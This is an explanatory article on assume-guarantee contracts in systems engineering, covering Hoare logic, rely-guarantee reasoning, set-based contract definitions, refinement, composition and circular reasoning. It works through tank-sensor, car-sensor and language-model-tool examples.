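# Assume-guarantee contracts and the failures that arise between components

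## Components, interfaces and failures of interaction

An assume-guarantee contract specifies one part of a larger system. It pairs an assumption, which is what the part needs from its surroundings, with a guarantee, which is what the part delivers if the assumption holds. Computer scientists developed the idea for programs from the late 1960s onwards, and in the 2000s researchers extended it to aircraft and cars, which many companies build together. The contracts are meant to catch failures that testing the parts one at a time tends to miss, in which the system goes wrong even though every part meets its specification.

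A *component* is a part of a system that engineers build and check as a unit, such as a sensor, a program or a valve. Its *environment* is everything it interacts with, including other components, the weather, the power supply and human operators. An *interface* is the wires, messages or shared memory through which a component and its environment affect each other. An *interface specification* is a written statement of what passes through the interface, including its format, units, ranges, timing and meaning. An *interaction failure* is a system failure in which each component met its own specification, or met the one its makers believed applied, as when a team follows a document that no longer fits the system.

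### Two parts that pass their tests

Suppose a water tank in the basement of an office block has a level sensor from one maker and a valve controller from another. The sensor bounces sound off the water and sends the level as a percentage once a second. When no clean echo returns, it repeats the last good value so that programs using its readings never have to handle a missing one. The sensor's specification describes this behaviour, and its maker tested it with foam on the water.

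The controller opens the inlet valve when the level falls below 40 and closes it at 80. It also closes the valve if five seconds pass without a reading, because the sensor may be broken. Its makers tested all of this with a box that imitates a sensor, which they unplugged to check the five-second rule.

When the components are connected and the level drops to 39 percent, the valve opens and water rushes in. By the time the level reaches 55 percent, the inflow has raised a layer of foam. The sensor loses its echo and keeps sending 55 every second. The controller receives each reading on time and within the right range, so it keeps the valve open. The tank fills by one percent every ten seconds and overflows seven and a half minutes later.

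Neither part broke. The two makers agreed on format, units, range and timing, but not on what a reading meant. The sensor's maker used 55 for the last level the sensor could measure, while the controller's maker took it as the current level. The controller's design assumed that readings were fresh, but nobody had guaranteed that. By filling gaps with old readings, the sensor also kept the controller's safety rule from closing the valve, as it would have done if the readings had stopped.

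The *STPA Primer*, a guide to a hazard analysis method based on systems theory, distinguishes accidents caused by failing components from "component interaction accidents" among parts that all work, and calls the latter increasingly common. Checking only how each part might break would miss these accidents. In his doctoral thesis, *The Algebra of Contracts*, Incer Romeo (2022) quotes the judgement that almost all failures of system integration occur at interfaces, mainly because specifications are incomplete, inconsistent or misunderstood. He adds that loosely constrained interfaces can leave designers so much freedom that correct implementations of each specification still cannot work together.

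### Why testing does not settle the matter

To test a component alone, someone has to build a stand-in for its environment based on their beliefs about it. If one of those beliefs is false, the component and the stand-in share the error, and the test passes. The controller's test box sent either fresh numbers or nothing because its builders thought those were the only two things a sensor does. The bench tests also left out a feedback loop. In the assembled system, the controller opens the valve, which creates the foam that blinds the sensor, whereas on the sensor maker's bench a technician supplied the foam.

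Testing the assembled system in every combination of conditions is impractical because there are too many combinations. Suppose a system has ten components, each with ten distinct conditions (for the sensor, these include clean echo, foam and loose cable). Testing the components separately takes 10 × 10 = 100 tests, but testing every combination takes 10 to the power 10, or ten billion. At one test a second, that is about 317 years, and an eleventh component would multiply the time by ten. The order and duration of conditions also matter, since foam that lasts eight minutes floods the basement but foam that clears after four does no harm. There are 10 to the power 30 possible sequences of just three combinations.

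Testers can run fewer tests by covering every *pair* of conditions rather than every full combination. Ten components form 45 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 4,500 in total. One run of the whole system covers 45 of these, and about 120 well-chosen runs cover them all. But these runs can miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as the tank's, which needs an open valve, foam, and foam that stays.

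With contracts, engineers can check components in pairs. Ten components form ninety ordered pairs, so checking what each component assumes about each of the others against what that other guarantees takes at most ninety comparisons. This works only if someone thought to write the assumptions down.

### From single programs to physical systems

In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), the British computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare gave programmers a notation for stating what must be true before a program runs and what will be true afterwards. He wrote P{Q}R to mean that if the statement P is true before program Q starts, then R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition, and later writers call R the postcondition. His example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. He proves, with no precondition, that when the program finishes, x equals the remainder plus y times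 the quotient, and the remainder is smaller than y. If y is zero, the subtraction never ends, but the theorem is still true because it covers only runs that finish.

Hoare's rule for joining two pieces of program already works like a contract check. If the first piece establishes exactly what the second requires, the pair guarantees the second piece's result whenever the first piece's precondition holds. Hoare also applied this approach to the machine that runs the program. Computers store whole numbers only up to some maximum, and they handle larger results differently. If the largest number is 3, then 3 + 1 may halt the program, or give 3, or give 0. A proof that depends on one of these conventions must list it among the preconditions, so that anyone who moves the program to another machine can see what to check.

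Hoare left out programs that run in parallel. A precondition is not enough for these, because another program can change the conditions after the program has started. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, described processes that communicate only through messages, using a pair of statements for each process modelled on pre- and postconditions. In *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties*, Stark (1986) explains that if the assumption has held for all messages before the latest, the guarantee must hold for all messages, including the latest. Without this offset of one message or a similar device, two processes that rely on each other could both violate their guarantees and still meet their specifications, because each violation would break the other process's assumption. Stark adds a condition to his proof rule to exclude that case.

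The situation is harder when tasks change the same variables. Jones brought this interference into a method for developing programs in *Development Methods for Computer Programs Including a Notion of Interference* (1981), and in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983) he set out two conditions to add to a specification. A rely-condition describes the changes a task can expect others to make, and a guarantee-condition limits the changes it may make itself. In one of his examples, several tasks search different portions of an array for the first entry with some property, and share a variable that holds the lowest position found so far. Each task relies on the variable never going up, and guarantees to change it only downwards, to a position where the property holds. The tasks can run together if each one's guarantee implies every other task's rely-condition.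 If a rely-condition is false, the specification does not constrain what the program does.

Applying that rule to the tank exposes a mismatch on paper, before anything is built. The controller relies on readings no more than five seconds old, but the sensor guarantees only one number a second between 0 and 100, which does not imply that the readings are recent enough. Jones argued for his method mainly because it catches such errors this early. Earlier methods proved the finished programs correct one by one and then checked that the proofs did not interfere, so they could expose a false assumption only after people had built on it. Jones acknowledged that he had shown his method to work only for a narrow class of problems and that it did not yet handle deadlock, in which tasks wait for each other forever.

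Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, turned the logic into a practical method for programmers and introduced the metaphor of a commercial contract. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) gives the example of a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs; the courier must deliver it within four hours. Each side's obligation is the other's benefit. The courier has no obligation if the package is too heavy, and under Meyer's No Hidden Clauses rule the client has no obligations beyond the listed terms. In Eiffel, a programmer writes the terms into the routine itself as preconditions and postconditions. A broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine.

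Meyer rejected the standard advice to check everything everywhere, even redundantly, and many programmers resisted his view. He held that redundant checks add code, and so add places for things to go wrong, and that exactly one side should be responsible for each condition. This approach is sensible when the contracts are complete, but riskier when they are not. Eiffel Software, which owns the Design by Contract trademark, cites the loss of the Ariane rocket as a lesson in the danger of omitting contracts, though the company has a commercial interest in promoting them.

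Engineers of physical systems came to contracts through their supply chains. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, recount that large aerospace and car companies once designed most of a vehicle in house. From the 1980s they bought whole subsystems from suppliers and assembled them, and errors surfaced late, at integration, where they caused delay and expense. Contracts offered a way to state each company's responsibilities in advance. But a brake or an engine controller keeps reacting, partly in continuous time, rather than taking an input and finishing with an answer. The 2007 theory therefore describes a component by the histories it allows, which are the ways the quantities at its interface may vary over time. Incer Romeo explains that the curves control engineers compute and the execution records computer scientists study are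 both histories in this sense, so one theory can cover both.

In the running example used by Benveniste and his co-authors, a monitoring unit shuts the system down if the control unit becomes faulty. Either unit can fail, but the contract for the whole system assumes that they do not both fail, which depends on chance as well as on how well the units are built. Contracts are commercially attractive because a manufacturer can check that the subsystem contracts together satisfy the requirement for the whole vehicle, give each contract to a different supplier, and know in advance that the assembled system will comply if every supplier does. That assurance applies to the mathematical model, and Incer Romeo warns that an analysis is only as good as the model's match with reality.

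### Behaviour derived from a design and behaviour known from samples

Hoare opened his paper by claiming that everything a program will do can, in principle, be deduced from its text. The proof of his division program, for example, covers every x and y, including pairs that no one will ever try. He contrasted proof with the ordinary practice of running some cases, fixing what looks wrong, and coming to believe after enough successes that the program will always work.

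Testing is the only way to check some components. One example is a neural network that detects pedestrians in photographs, a program whose output depends on many numbers adjusted by training on example images. Hoare's claim that a program's behaviour can be deduced from its text still applies in a narrow sense, because the text and the numbers determine the output for every image, and a computer can calculate it. But nobody can deduce that the output is correct, because nobody knows how to define "this image contains a pedestrian" precisely in terms of pixels. Developers therefore run the network on images that people have labelled and count the correct answers. If it gets 970 out of 1,000 right, they can expect similar accuracy on the road only if the images a car meets resemble the sample. This is again an assumption about the environment, but it covers how often things occur as well as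 which things can occur.

The two sorts of component differ in how much of the property that matters can be deduced, which is nearly all of it for the division program and nearly none for the pedestrian detector. The line between them is not sharp. The sensor's makers can deduce a good deal from physics, but they still measure its accuracy. Even Hoare's proofs depend on hardware, and he conceded that confidence in them is limited by the reliability of the electronics.

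### Language models, tools and scaffolds

A *language model* is a neural network that takes a text and computes the probability of every fragment that could come next. A small program uses these probabilities to pick a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the reply is complete. The picking usually involves chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Developers know how such a component behaves almost entirely from samples of its output. Its input can be any text, and developers can seldom write a formula for a good answer.

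The model by itself only produces text. A *tool* is outside software, such as a search engine, a calculator or a database, that the model can use by producing a *tool call*, a structured request with the tool's name and inputs. The *scaffold* is the software around the model. It builds the text the model receives (the prompt), runs the tool calls, keeps the memory of earlier steps and decides when to stop.

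Suppose the manager of the office block has an assistant of this kind and asks it whether the tank has room for a delivery that would fill a third of it. The scaffold puts the question into a prompt along with a list of tools. The model outputs a call to the tool that reads the tank, and the scaffold runs the tool, which fetches the sensor's latest number, 55. The scaffold adds "level: 55 percent" to the prompt and runs the model again, and the model answers yes. That answer follows from the text in the prompt, but foam has covered the water for six minutes and the real level is 91 percent. A check for stale readings in the scaffold would not have helped, because the reading's only timestamp was the time the sensor sent it, one second earlier.

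## What an assume-guarantee contract says

An assume-guarantee contract can state a requirement, such as the tank controller's need for fresh readings, precisely enough for a program to check it. The definition below follows Benveniste and colleagues, who wrote "promise" where later authors write "guarantee". Researchers still use this definition, as in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026).

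Suppose a company sells a speed sensor for cars. Its contract assumes that the temperature around the sensor stays between −40 and 85 °C, and guarantees that the reported speed is always within 1 metre per second (m/s) of the true speed.

### A pair of sets

The contract concerns temperature, true speed and reported speed. A *behaviour* is one history of all three, like the log of a single drive. The theory starts from the set of all conceivable behaviours, even absurd ones in which a parked car has a reported speed of 50 m/s.

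The assumption A is the set of behaviours in which the temperature stays in range throughout. The guarantee G is the set of behaviours in which the error never exceeds 1 m/s. The contract is the pair (A, G). Since A doesn't limit the error and G doesn't limit the temperature, a behaviour can belong to both sets, only one, or neither.

A component is also a set of behaviours, written M. For the sensor, M contains every log that could result from a drive with that sensor fitted. It includes drives at 95 °C, because the sensor does not control the weather. The component *satisfies* the contract when

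M ∩ A ⊆ G.

The symbol ∩ gives the behaviours that two sets share, and ⊆ means that every member of the set on its left is also in the set on its right. The formula means that in every possible drive with this sensor, if the temperature stays within the range, the error is at most 1 m/s.

The same condition can take the form M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A. Here ¬A, or "not-A", is the set of all behaviours outside A, and ∪ joins two sets into one. To see that the two formulas agree, take any behaviour of the component. If it lies in A, both formulas require it to lie in G. If it lies outside A, neither requires anything more of it, because M ∩ A leaves it out and ¬A already contains it. Four drives on which nothing changes from start to finish cover the possible cases:

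| Temperature | True speed | Reported speed | In A? | In G? | In G ∪ ¬A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 30 m/s | 30.6 m/s | yes | yes | yes |
| 20 °C | 30 m/s | 33 m/s | yes | no | no |
| 95 °C | 30 m/s | 30.6 m/s | no | yes | yes |
| 95 °C | 30 m/s | 33 m/s | no | no | yes |

Only the drive at 20 °C with a reading of 33 m/s shows that a sensor violates its contract. Proving that any component violates its contract requires just one such drive, inside A and outside G.

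Suppose a magnetic sensor, which counts the teeth of a turning wheel, errs by at most 0.8 m/s between −40 and 85 °C. Above 85 °C its electronics drift and it can be wrong by 6 m/s. It satisfies the contract because all its bad drives lie outside A. An optical sensor, which watches the road surface pass, errs by no more than 0.2 m/s at most temperatures, but below −30 °C frost forms on its lens and the error can reach 3 m/s. It violates the contract, although most drivers would get better readings from it. Whether a sensor satisfies the contract doesn't depend on how rare very cold mornings are, so a component whose behavior is known only statistically needs a different kind of guarantee.

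A real sensor that can make an error of 10 m/s in the first minute of a drive violates the contract, even if that drive reaches 90 °C in its last minute. A and G are sets of whole drives, so the hot drive lies outside A and does not itself violate the contract. But the sensor's output cannot depend on later temperatures, so the sensor can make the same error on a drive that begins identically and stays cool. That cool drive belongs to M and to A but not to G.

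### Saturated contracts

Two contracts with different guarantees can set the same requirements. If a maker replaces G with G ∪ ¬A, the same components satisfy the contract as before, because the added behaviours all lie outside A and so do not affect whether the drives in M ∩ A meet the guarantee. The contract also suits the same cars, because the assumption has not changed. The new guarantee is "the error is at most 1 m/s, or the temperature leaves the range at some point". A contract whose guarantee includes all of ¬A is called *saturated*.

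In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021), Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin proved the equivalence in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. As far as they knew, nobody had formally proved a contract theory correct before, even though engineers rely on such theories to verify other things.

After saturation, checking whether a component M satisfies the contract takes a single comparison, M ⊆ G. The saturated guarantee is also the largest component that satisfies the contract, meaning that every other such component is a subset of it. Equivalent contracts have the same saturated form, which keeps the formulas for combining contracts short.

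Incer Romeo shows that the original G cannot be recovered from the saturated one, because many different guarantees lead to the same result. Suppose the sensor's maker adds to G that the reported speed drops to zero above 85 °C. The addition has no effect, because every drive it concerns lies outside A. To promise something about drives above 85 °C, the maker has to widen A to include them.

Incer Romeo prefers to leave guarantees unsaturated when people will read them. His example is a voltage amplifier that assumes an input below 2 volts and guarantees an output equal to its input. The saturated guarantee adds "or the input is at least 2 volts", which is correct but gives a designer no new information. Computers have to work out ¬A, and Benveniste and colleagues warned in 2007 that many useful kinds of model have no exact way to do so. The sets may also be infinite, so *Pacti* (2023) represents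 contracts as formulas over named variables, which a program can manipulate.

### Consistency and compatibility

Some contracts are impossible to fulfil. Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger (2014), in *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design*, call a contract *consistent* if at least one component can satisfy it, and *compatible* if at least one environment can meet its assumption. An environment, like a component, is a set of behaviours, and it meets the assumption when all of them lie in A. For example, a car whose sensor housing always stays between −30 and 70 °C meets the assumption.

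The formula for satisfaction alone would make every contract consistent, because a component with no behaviours has none that could violate a contract. Nobody can build such a component, and the 2007 theory excludes it by dividing the quantities into those the component controls and those the environment controls. A real component must have at least one behaviour for every possible history of the quantities it does not control, a property called *receptiveness*. For example, the speed sensor controls only the reported speed, so it must give some reading for any weather and any way of driving.

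Under this condition, a contract can be inconsistent in ways that matter in practice. Suppose the dashboard's designers want a guarantee that the reported speed never exceeds 50 m/s, because the dial ends there. A sensor could meet either this guarantee or the limit on error, but not both. When the car travels at 60 m/s, the limit on error requires a reading between 59 and 61 m/s, which the new guarantee forbids. A guarantee that the temperature will stay below 60 °C is also inconsistent, but because only the sensor's environment controls the temperature.

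The reverse mistake makes a contract incompatible. If the sensor's maker *assumes* that the reported speed never exceeds 50 m/s, no car can meet the assumption, because the sensor, not the car, produces that number. This mistake is easy to spot in a one-line contract but harder to spot when two components are connected, because each becomes part of the other's environment.

### Refinement

Suppose a carmaker has designed its brakes around the original contract, and a supplier offers a radar sensor whose contract assumes −50 to 105 °C and guarantees an error of at most 0.5 m/s. The carmaker can accept the sensor without rechecking the brakes because its contract *refines* the original. A contract (A′, G′) refines a contract (A, G) when A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G, meaning that it allows at least the same environments and permits no additional behaviors.

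A larger assumption set is easier for the car to meet because it allows more drives, while a smaller guarantee set is harder for the sensor to meet because it allows fewer. It follows from the definition that every sensor that satisfies the radar contract also satisfies the original, and every car that met the original assumption meets the new one. Bertrand Meyer imposed the same rule on inheritance in Eiffel, where a class, or program module, can be built as a variant of an existing one. The new class may weaken the preconditions and strengthen the postconditions, so callers written for the old class can use it safely.

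The magnetic sensor satisfies the original contract but not the radar contract, since its error can reach 0.8 m/s. Some pairs of contracts cannot be ranked. A contract for −20 to 60 °C with an error of 0.1 m/s has a tighter guarantee and a narrower assumption than the original, so neither refines the other. A carmaker that sells only in mild climates might prefer the narrower contract, but would have to recheck its design first.

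The comparison can give the wrong answer unless both contracts are saturated. Suppose a maker assumes −50 to 105 °C and guarantees an error of at most 1 m/s between −40 and 85 °C and at most 3 m/s at other temperatures. This contract is better than the original, yet its guarantee is not a subset of the original G, because it allows a drive at 95 °C with an error of 2.5 m/s. Saturating the original contract fixes this, because that drive lies outside the original assumption and therefore belongs to G ∪ ¬A. Kastenbaum and colleagues also proved in Coq that, for saturated contracts, the set comparison holds exactly when one contract can safely replace the other.

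### Documents that resemble a contract

A *data type* or schema (a description of the fields a message must have) for a speed sensor might require the speed to be a number between 0 and 100 with one decimal place. A reading of 30.0 would pass even when the car is standing still, because the schema restricts only the form of a message. A schema can therefore form one part of a guarantee. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) argue in *Contracts for System Design* that interface descriptions of this kind generally contain too little information for someone else to build a neighbouring component safely.

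An *assertion* is a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false when execution reaches it. The sensor's software could assert that its thermometer shows less than 85 °C. It could not assert that the error is below 1 m/s, because its only information about the true speed is the measurement itself. An assertion also tests only the current run, whereas the contract covers every possible run. Meyer's preconditions and postconditions are more like a contract because they divide responsibility between two sides, but they apply only to a single call of a routine.

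A *test suite* samples the behaviours in M. A laboratory that tests every whole degree from −40 to 85 °C at each of 70 speeds makes 126 × 70 = 8,820 runs, and may still miss a fault that appears only after an hour at −35 °C. The contract helps engineers design the tests because it identifies which runs can reveal a breach. A sensor failure at 95 °C is useful to know about but does not breach the contract. The lecture *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) associates each contract with a pair of tests, one for the component and one for its environment. Only a failed test is conclusive, because it shows that the component or environment does not conform.

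A requirement on the whole system, such as "the car stops within 40 metres from 20 m/s", does not determine what each component must do. The brakes, tyres, road and speed sensor all affect the stopping distance. Engineers can turn the requirement into a contract for the car by adding assumptions about the road and the driver. They still have to divide it among the components, and they record that division in a contract for each component.

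A *legal contract*, the source of Meyer's metaphor, binds people. It deals with price, delivery and damages, and a court may ask whether a party took reasonable care. M ∩ A ⊆ G includes none of this, and a single drive that satisfies A but violates G falsifies it, whoever was at fault. The assumption also places no obligation on the buyer, unlike the 5-kilogram limit in Meyer's courier example. If the engine heats the sensor to 90 °C, the buyer has not broken the sensor's contract, and the contract guarantees nothing for that drive. For someone to be responsible for the temperature, a limit on it has to be a guarantee in another contract, such as the one for the sensor's housing.

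### Contracts that hold and are useless

A contract can meet the formal definition and still be useless. Suppose a typing error reverses the range, so that the sensor's contract assumes a temperature of at least 85 °C and at most −40 °C. No behaviour meets this assumption, so A is the empty set, and so is M ∩ A. The empty set is a subset of every set, so every component satisfies the contract, including one that outputs random numbers. Logicians say that the components satisfy it *vacuously*. This is the loosest possible contract, because every other contract refines it.

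Checking for compatibility catches that error, because no environment can meet an empty assumption. It does not catch an assumption that is possible but false of every real drive, such as that the temperature never changes by even a thousandth of a degree. Incer Romeo mentions work by Mangeruca and co-authors that tries to exclude vacuous components by judging how completely a contract covers the requirements it should serve. Catching such an assumption requires information from outside the contract, because the pair (A, G) doesn't specify which drives people will actually make.

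An assumption can also hold in some conditions but not in the ones a buyer needs. A sensor that guarantees an error of 0.01 m/s between 19.9 and 20.1 °C may be an excellent laboratory instrument. Its contract is consistent and compatible, but no car can use it. A carmaker discovers this by writing down the contract it needs and checking whether the seller's contract refines it. It doesn't, because the seller's assumption excludes almost every drive. Without its own contract, the carmaker would have nothing to compare the seller's contract with, and sellers have a reason to keep adding assumptions, since each one removes drives on which their product could fail. Benveniste and colleagues report that incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use, such as missing information on failure modes or on interference through shared resources, are a recurrent cause of costly rework between companies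 and their suppliers.

The remaining problem is that a guarantee can be too weak. If the sensor assumes that the car travels at between 0 and 70 m/s and guarantees an error of at most 70 m/s, a box that always reports zero satisfies the contract. Few buyers would overlook that, but they might well accept a guarantee that every reading the sensor sends is within 1 m/s of the true speed, which a sensor that sends nothing also satisfies. The contract used in this section avoids the problem only because its model gives the reported speed a value at every moment. In a model where the sensor sends separate messages, the guarantee must also require that a message arrives, say, every tenth of a second. Regular messages are not enough either, since the tank's sensor sent one every second until the basement flooded. The guarantee must require each reading to be within 1 m/s of the true speed at the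 moment of sending, so that a sensor repeating an old number violates it as soon as the speed has changed by more than 1 m/s.

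## How contracts combine

Suppose the carmaker connects the speed sensor to a cruise controller. The controller's contract assumes that the reported speed is always within 0.5 m/s of the true speed, and guarantees that the car stays within 2 m/s of the speed the driver has set. (The controller's maker counts the engine and brakes as part of the controller.) The sensor still assumes −40 to 85 °C and guarantees an error of at most 1 m/s. The carmaker wants to derive a single contract for the pair from these two, without examining how either component works internally. This derivation is called *composition*.

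### The composition rule

For saturated contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), Mazo, Compton and colleagues (2024), in *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures*, state the rule as

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

The combined contract includes both guarantees, because any drive of the connected pair is also a drive of the sensor and a drive of the controller. Its assumption contains the drives that satisfy both assumptions, plus every drive in which a component breaks its guarantee. Adding these failures makes the assumption larger and so easier for the environment to meet. The environment is not responsible if the controller's assumption fails only because the sensor broke its guarantee. Each component's guarantee can therefore *discharge* the other's assumption, and the outside world (the weather, the road, the driver and the remainder of the car) has to meet the rest.

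The table applies the rule to four drives. In all of them the car stays within 2 m/s of the set speed.

| Temperature | Sensor error | In A if the sensor guarantees 1 m/s? | In A if it guarantees 0.4 m/s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 0.3 m/s | yes | yes |
| 20 °C | 0.8 m/s | no | yes |
| 20 °C | 1.5 m/s | yes | yes |
| 95 °C | 0.3 m/s | no | no |

On the drive with an error of 0.8 m/s, the original sensor keeps its guarantee, but the controller's assumption is false. To meet A, the environment would have to keep the error from ever falling between 0.5 and 1 m/s, and no environment can, because the sensor produces the reading. The contract for the pair is therefore incompatible, and the carmaker finds this out by comparing two numbers before anyone builds a car. A road test might miss the problem, because the magnetic sensor's error can reach 0.8 m/s but could easily stay below 0.5 m/s on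 a mild afternoon.

If the supplier tightens the guarantee to an error of at most 0.4 m/s, every drive between −40 and 85 °C lies in A, because either the error stays within that bound and both assumptions hold, or it exceeds the bound and the sensor has broken its guarantee. The carmaker no longer has to ensure the accuracy that the controller assumes. It must still ensure the temperature range, because neither component controls the temperature. If the controller had also assumed slopes of at most 6 percent, the carmaker would have to ensure that too.

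Mazo and colleagues define composition as the smallest contract, in the order of refinement, that meets two conditions. Components that satisfy their own contracts must together satisfy it, and any environment that meets its assumption must, together with either component, meet the other component's assumption. The smallest contract is the strictest, so it states the most that can be concluded from the two contracts alone. Composition also preserves refinement, so if the carmaker switches to the radar sensor, with its error of 0.5 m/s between −50 and 105 °C, the controller still works and the pair tolerates a wider range of temperatures.

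Carmakers usually start with a requirement for the whole car, for example a contract that assumes temperatures of −30 to 70 °C and guarantees a speed within 3 m/s of the set speed. They then need to know whether the suppliers' contracts together satisfy it. *Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming* (Sharf, Besselink and Johansson, 2021) reduces that question to three checks when one component feeds another.

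1. The car's assumption must imply the sensor's. It does, because −30 to 70 °C lies within −40 to 85 °C.
2. The car's assumption and the sensor's guarantee must imply the controller's assumption. They do, because an error of at most 0.4 m/s is also at most 0.5 m/s.
3. All of these and the controller's guarantee must imply the car's guarantee. They do, because a speed within 2 m/s of the set speed is also within 3 m/s of it.

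If the contracts consist of linear inequalities, which limit weighted sums of quantities, a computer can do every check by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest value such a sum can take. The number of linear programs to solve grows in proportion to the number of specifications. The results are exact, provided that any history that has obeyed the limits so far can continue to obey them. Sharf and colleagues tried the method on a car following another, with noisy measurements and a varying delay.

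Intersecting two contracts makes sense only if they describe the same quantities. In a robot, a fast controller may handle continuously varying motor torques, while a planner chooses only which region to visit next. Mazo and colleagues connect such layers with translations. One samples a continuous signal at fixed intervals, a second replaces each position with the name of its region, and a third keeps only the moments when the region changes. Each translation has an inverse that returns every detailed history consistent with the coarse one. For sampling, these histories are the curves that stay within a stated margin of straight lines between the samples. The planner's designers can then work with regions alone, and the margin becomes part of the contract for the layer below.

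### Several contracts on one component

A component often has several contracts because different teams deal with its accuracy, timing and safety. Engineers call these aspects *viewpoints*. Suppose three teams write contracts for the speed sensor:

- The function team assumes −40 to 85 °C and guarantees an error of at most 0.4 m/s.
- The timing team assumes a supply of at least 9 volts and guarantees a fresh measurement every tenth of a second.
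- The safety team assumes nothing and guarantees that the sensor reports zero whenever the supply falls below 9 volts.

*Conjunction* combines these into one contract that the sensor satisfies exactly when it satisfies all three. Each guarantee applies whenever its own assumption holds. At 95 °C and 12 volts, for example, the sensor must still deliver fresh measurements, but they need not be accurate.

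Combining the contracts exposes a conflict. If the supply drops to 8 volts on a mild day while the car travels at 30 m/s, the function contract requires a reading between 29.6 and 30.4 m/s and the safety contract requires zero. Each contract is consistent by itself, but no sensor can satisfy both. The function team can resolve the conflict by adding the 9-volt minimum to its assumption.

Incer Romeo and his co-workers also use an operation called *merging*, which he thinks sometimes matches designers' intentions better. A merged contract requires anything of the component only if both assumptions hold, so a sensor with merged function and timing contracts could send its measurements late at 95 °C. Conjunction has the same guarantee as composition, and its assumption is the lighter one, as the formulas for saturated contracts show:

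| Operation | What it combines | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | contracts of two connected components | (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) | G₁ ∩ G₂ |
| Conjunction | two contracts on one component, each binding under its own assumption | A₁ ∪ A₂ | G₁ ∩ G₂ |
| Merging | two contracts on one component, binding only under both assumptions | A₁ ∩ A₂ | (G₁ ∩ G₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ A₂) |

### When each component relies on the other

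The sensor needed nothing from the controller, so the carmaker could begin with the sensor's guarantee and reason along the chain. Suppose instead that the sensor is accurate only while the car accelerates at less than 3 m/s², and that the controller keeps acceleration below 3 m/s² only while the sensor is accurate. Each guarantee would satisfy the other component's assumption, but concluding from this that both guarantees hold would be circular. The computer scientists Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport acknowledged this circularity in *Composing Specifications* (1993) and noted that such reasoning is not always valid.

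*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows the difference with two small processes. One controls a variable c and repeatedly copies d into it, while the other controls d and repeatedly copies c into it. Both variables start at 0. If d always equals 0, then so does c, and vice versa. The conclusion that both stay at 0 forever is correct.

The same two processes satisfy another pair of contracts. The first process guarantees that if d eventually equals 1, then c eventually equals 1, because it copies d into c. The second guarantees that if c eventually equals 1, then d does too. But it doesn't follow that both variables eventually reach 1. Each process changes its variable only after the other has done so, so both stay at 0.

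The two cases differ in whether a violation must happen at a particular step. Suppose one of the variables left 0, and consider the first step at which it did. Both assumptions had held until then, so each process was still bound to keep its variable at 0, and the change would break a guarantee before any assumption had failed. There can therefore be no first violation, and so no violation at all. The argument works for any *safety property*, which is a property that can be violated only at a particular instant. A violation of "eventually equals 1" has no such instant, because at every step the process might still act later. Abadi and Lamport therefore call it a sin of omission. Jones's method could not yet handle this deadlock.

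The composition rule for sets of behaviours does not capture this distinction. In the first case, G₁ ∩ G₂ contains the runs in which both variables stay at 0, but also runs in which both leave 0, because each guarantee allows its own variable to leave 0 if the other does. In the second case, it contains the runs in which both reach 1 and those in which neither does. The rule is correct in both cases, but in the first it is too weak to prove the true conclusion that both variables stay at 0. That proof has to use the order of events.

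Abadi and Lamport therefore strengthen the contract. If the environment meets the assumption up to step n, the component must meet its guarantee up to step n + 1. Misra and Chandy had used the same offset for processes that exchange messages. Abadi and Lamport had earlier used the plain form, in which the guarantee must hold if the assumption holds. That form permits a component to break its guarantee first if the environment breaks the assumption later. No real component can use this permission, because it would have to predict what the environment will do. The speed sensor, for example, cannot know that a drive will end at 90 °C. The same components satisfy both forms, but the stronger one makes the rules for composition simpler.

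The offset also shows why delay matters. If the two processes copied each other instantly, no earlier step would hold them at 0, and both variables could jump together to any shared value. To reason this way about the sensor and the controller, an engineer has to establish that neither reacts instantly to the other.

Sound circular reasoning can be useful in ordinary programs. Abadi and Lamport describe a program that finds the greatest common divisor of a and b with two processes. One subtracts b from a when a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b when b is larger. Starting from 12 and 18, they reach 12 and 6, then 6 and 6. If the first process makes a private copy of b before subtracting, it works correctly only if b does not change before the subtraction is done. The second process guarantees this because it changes b only when b is larger, and the first process likewise guarantees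 that it changes a only when a is larger. Each assumption is much simpler than a full description of the other process, so checking the processes separately takes less work than checking them together.

For a property like "eventually equals 1", something has to break the circle, such as one process setting its variable to 1 after ten steps whatever the other does. Abadi and Lamport advise writing each assumption as a safety property and moving any dependence on eventual action into the guarantee, where a proof has to deal with it explicitly.

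*On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) shows that several sound circular reasoning rules cannot prove every true property of a combined system, and gives a new rule that can. It also shows how to efficiently convert proofs that use its circular rules into non-circular proofs and back, so for those rules, at least, circularity is a convenience for whoever writes the proof.

Even with a sound rule, composition can require an assumption that appears in neither contract. Abadi and Lamport connect two queues, each holding up to N items, and try to prove that they behave like one queue holding 2N + 1, with the extra item in the channel between them. In one common way of modelling programs, where only one component acts at a time, the proof fails because the two contracts allow both queues to change their outputs in the same step, but the contract for the single large queue does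 not. They have to add a condition that forbids simultaneous changes. By 1995 they had applied their composition theorem only to toy examples, and they thought that most practical work could avoid it by starting from a complete system and dividing it up.

### Secrecy

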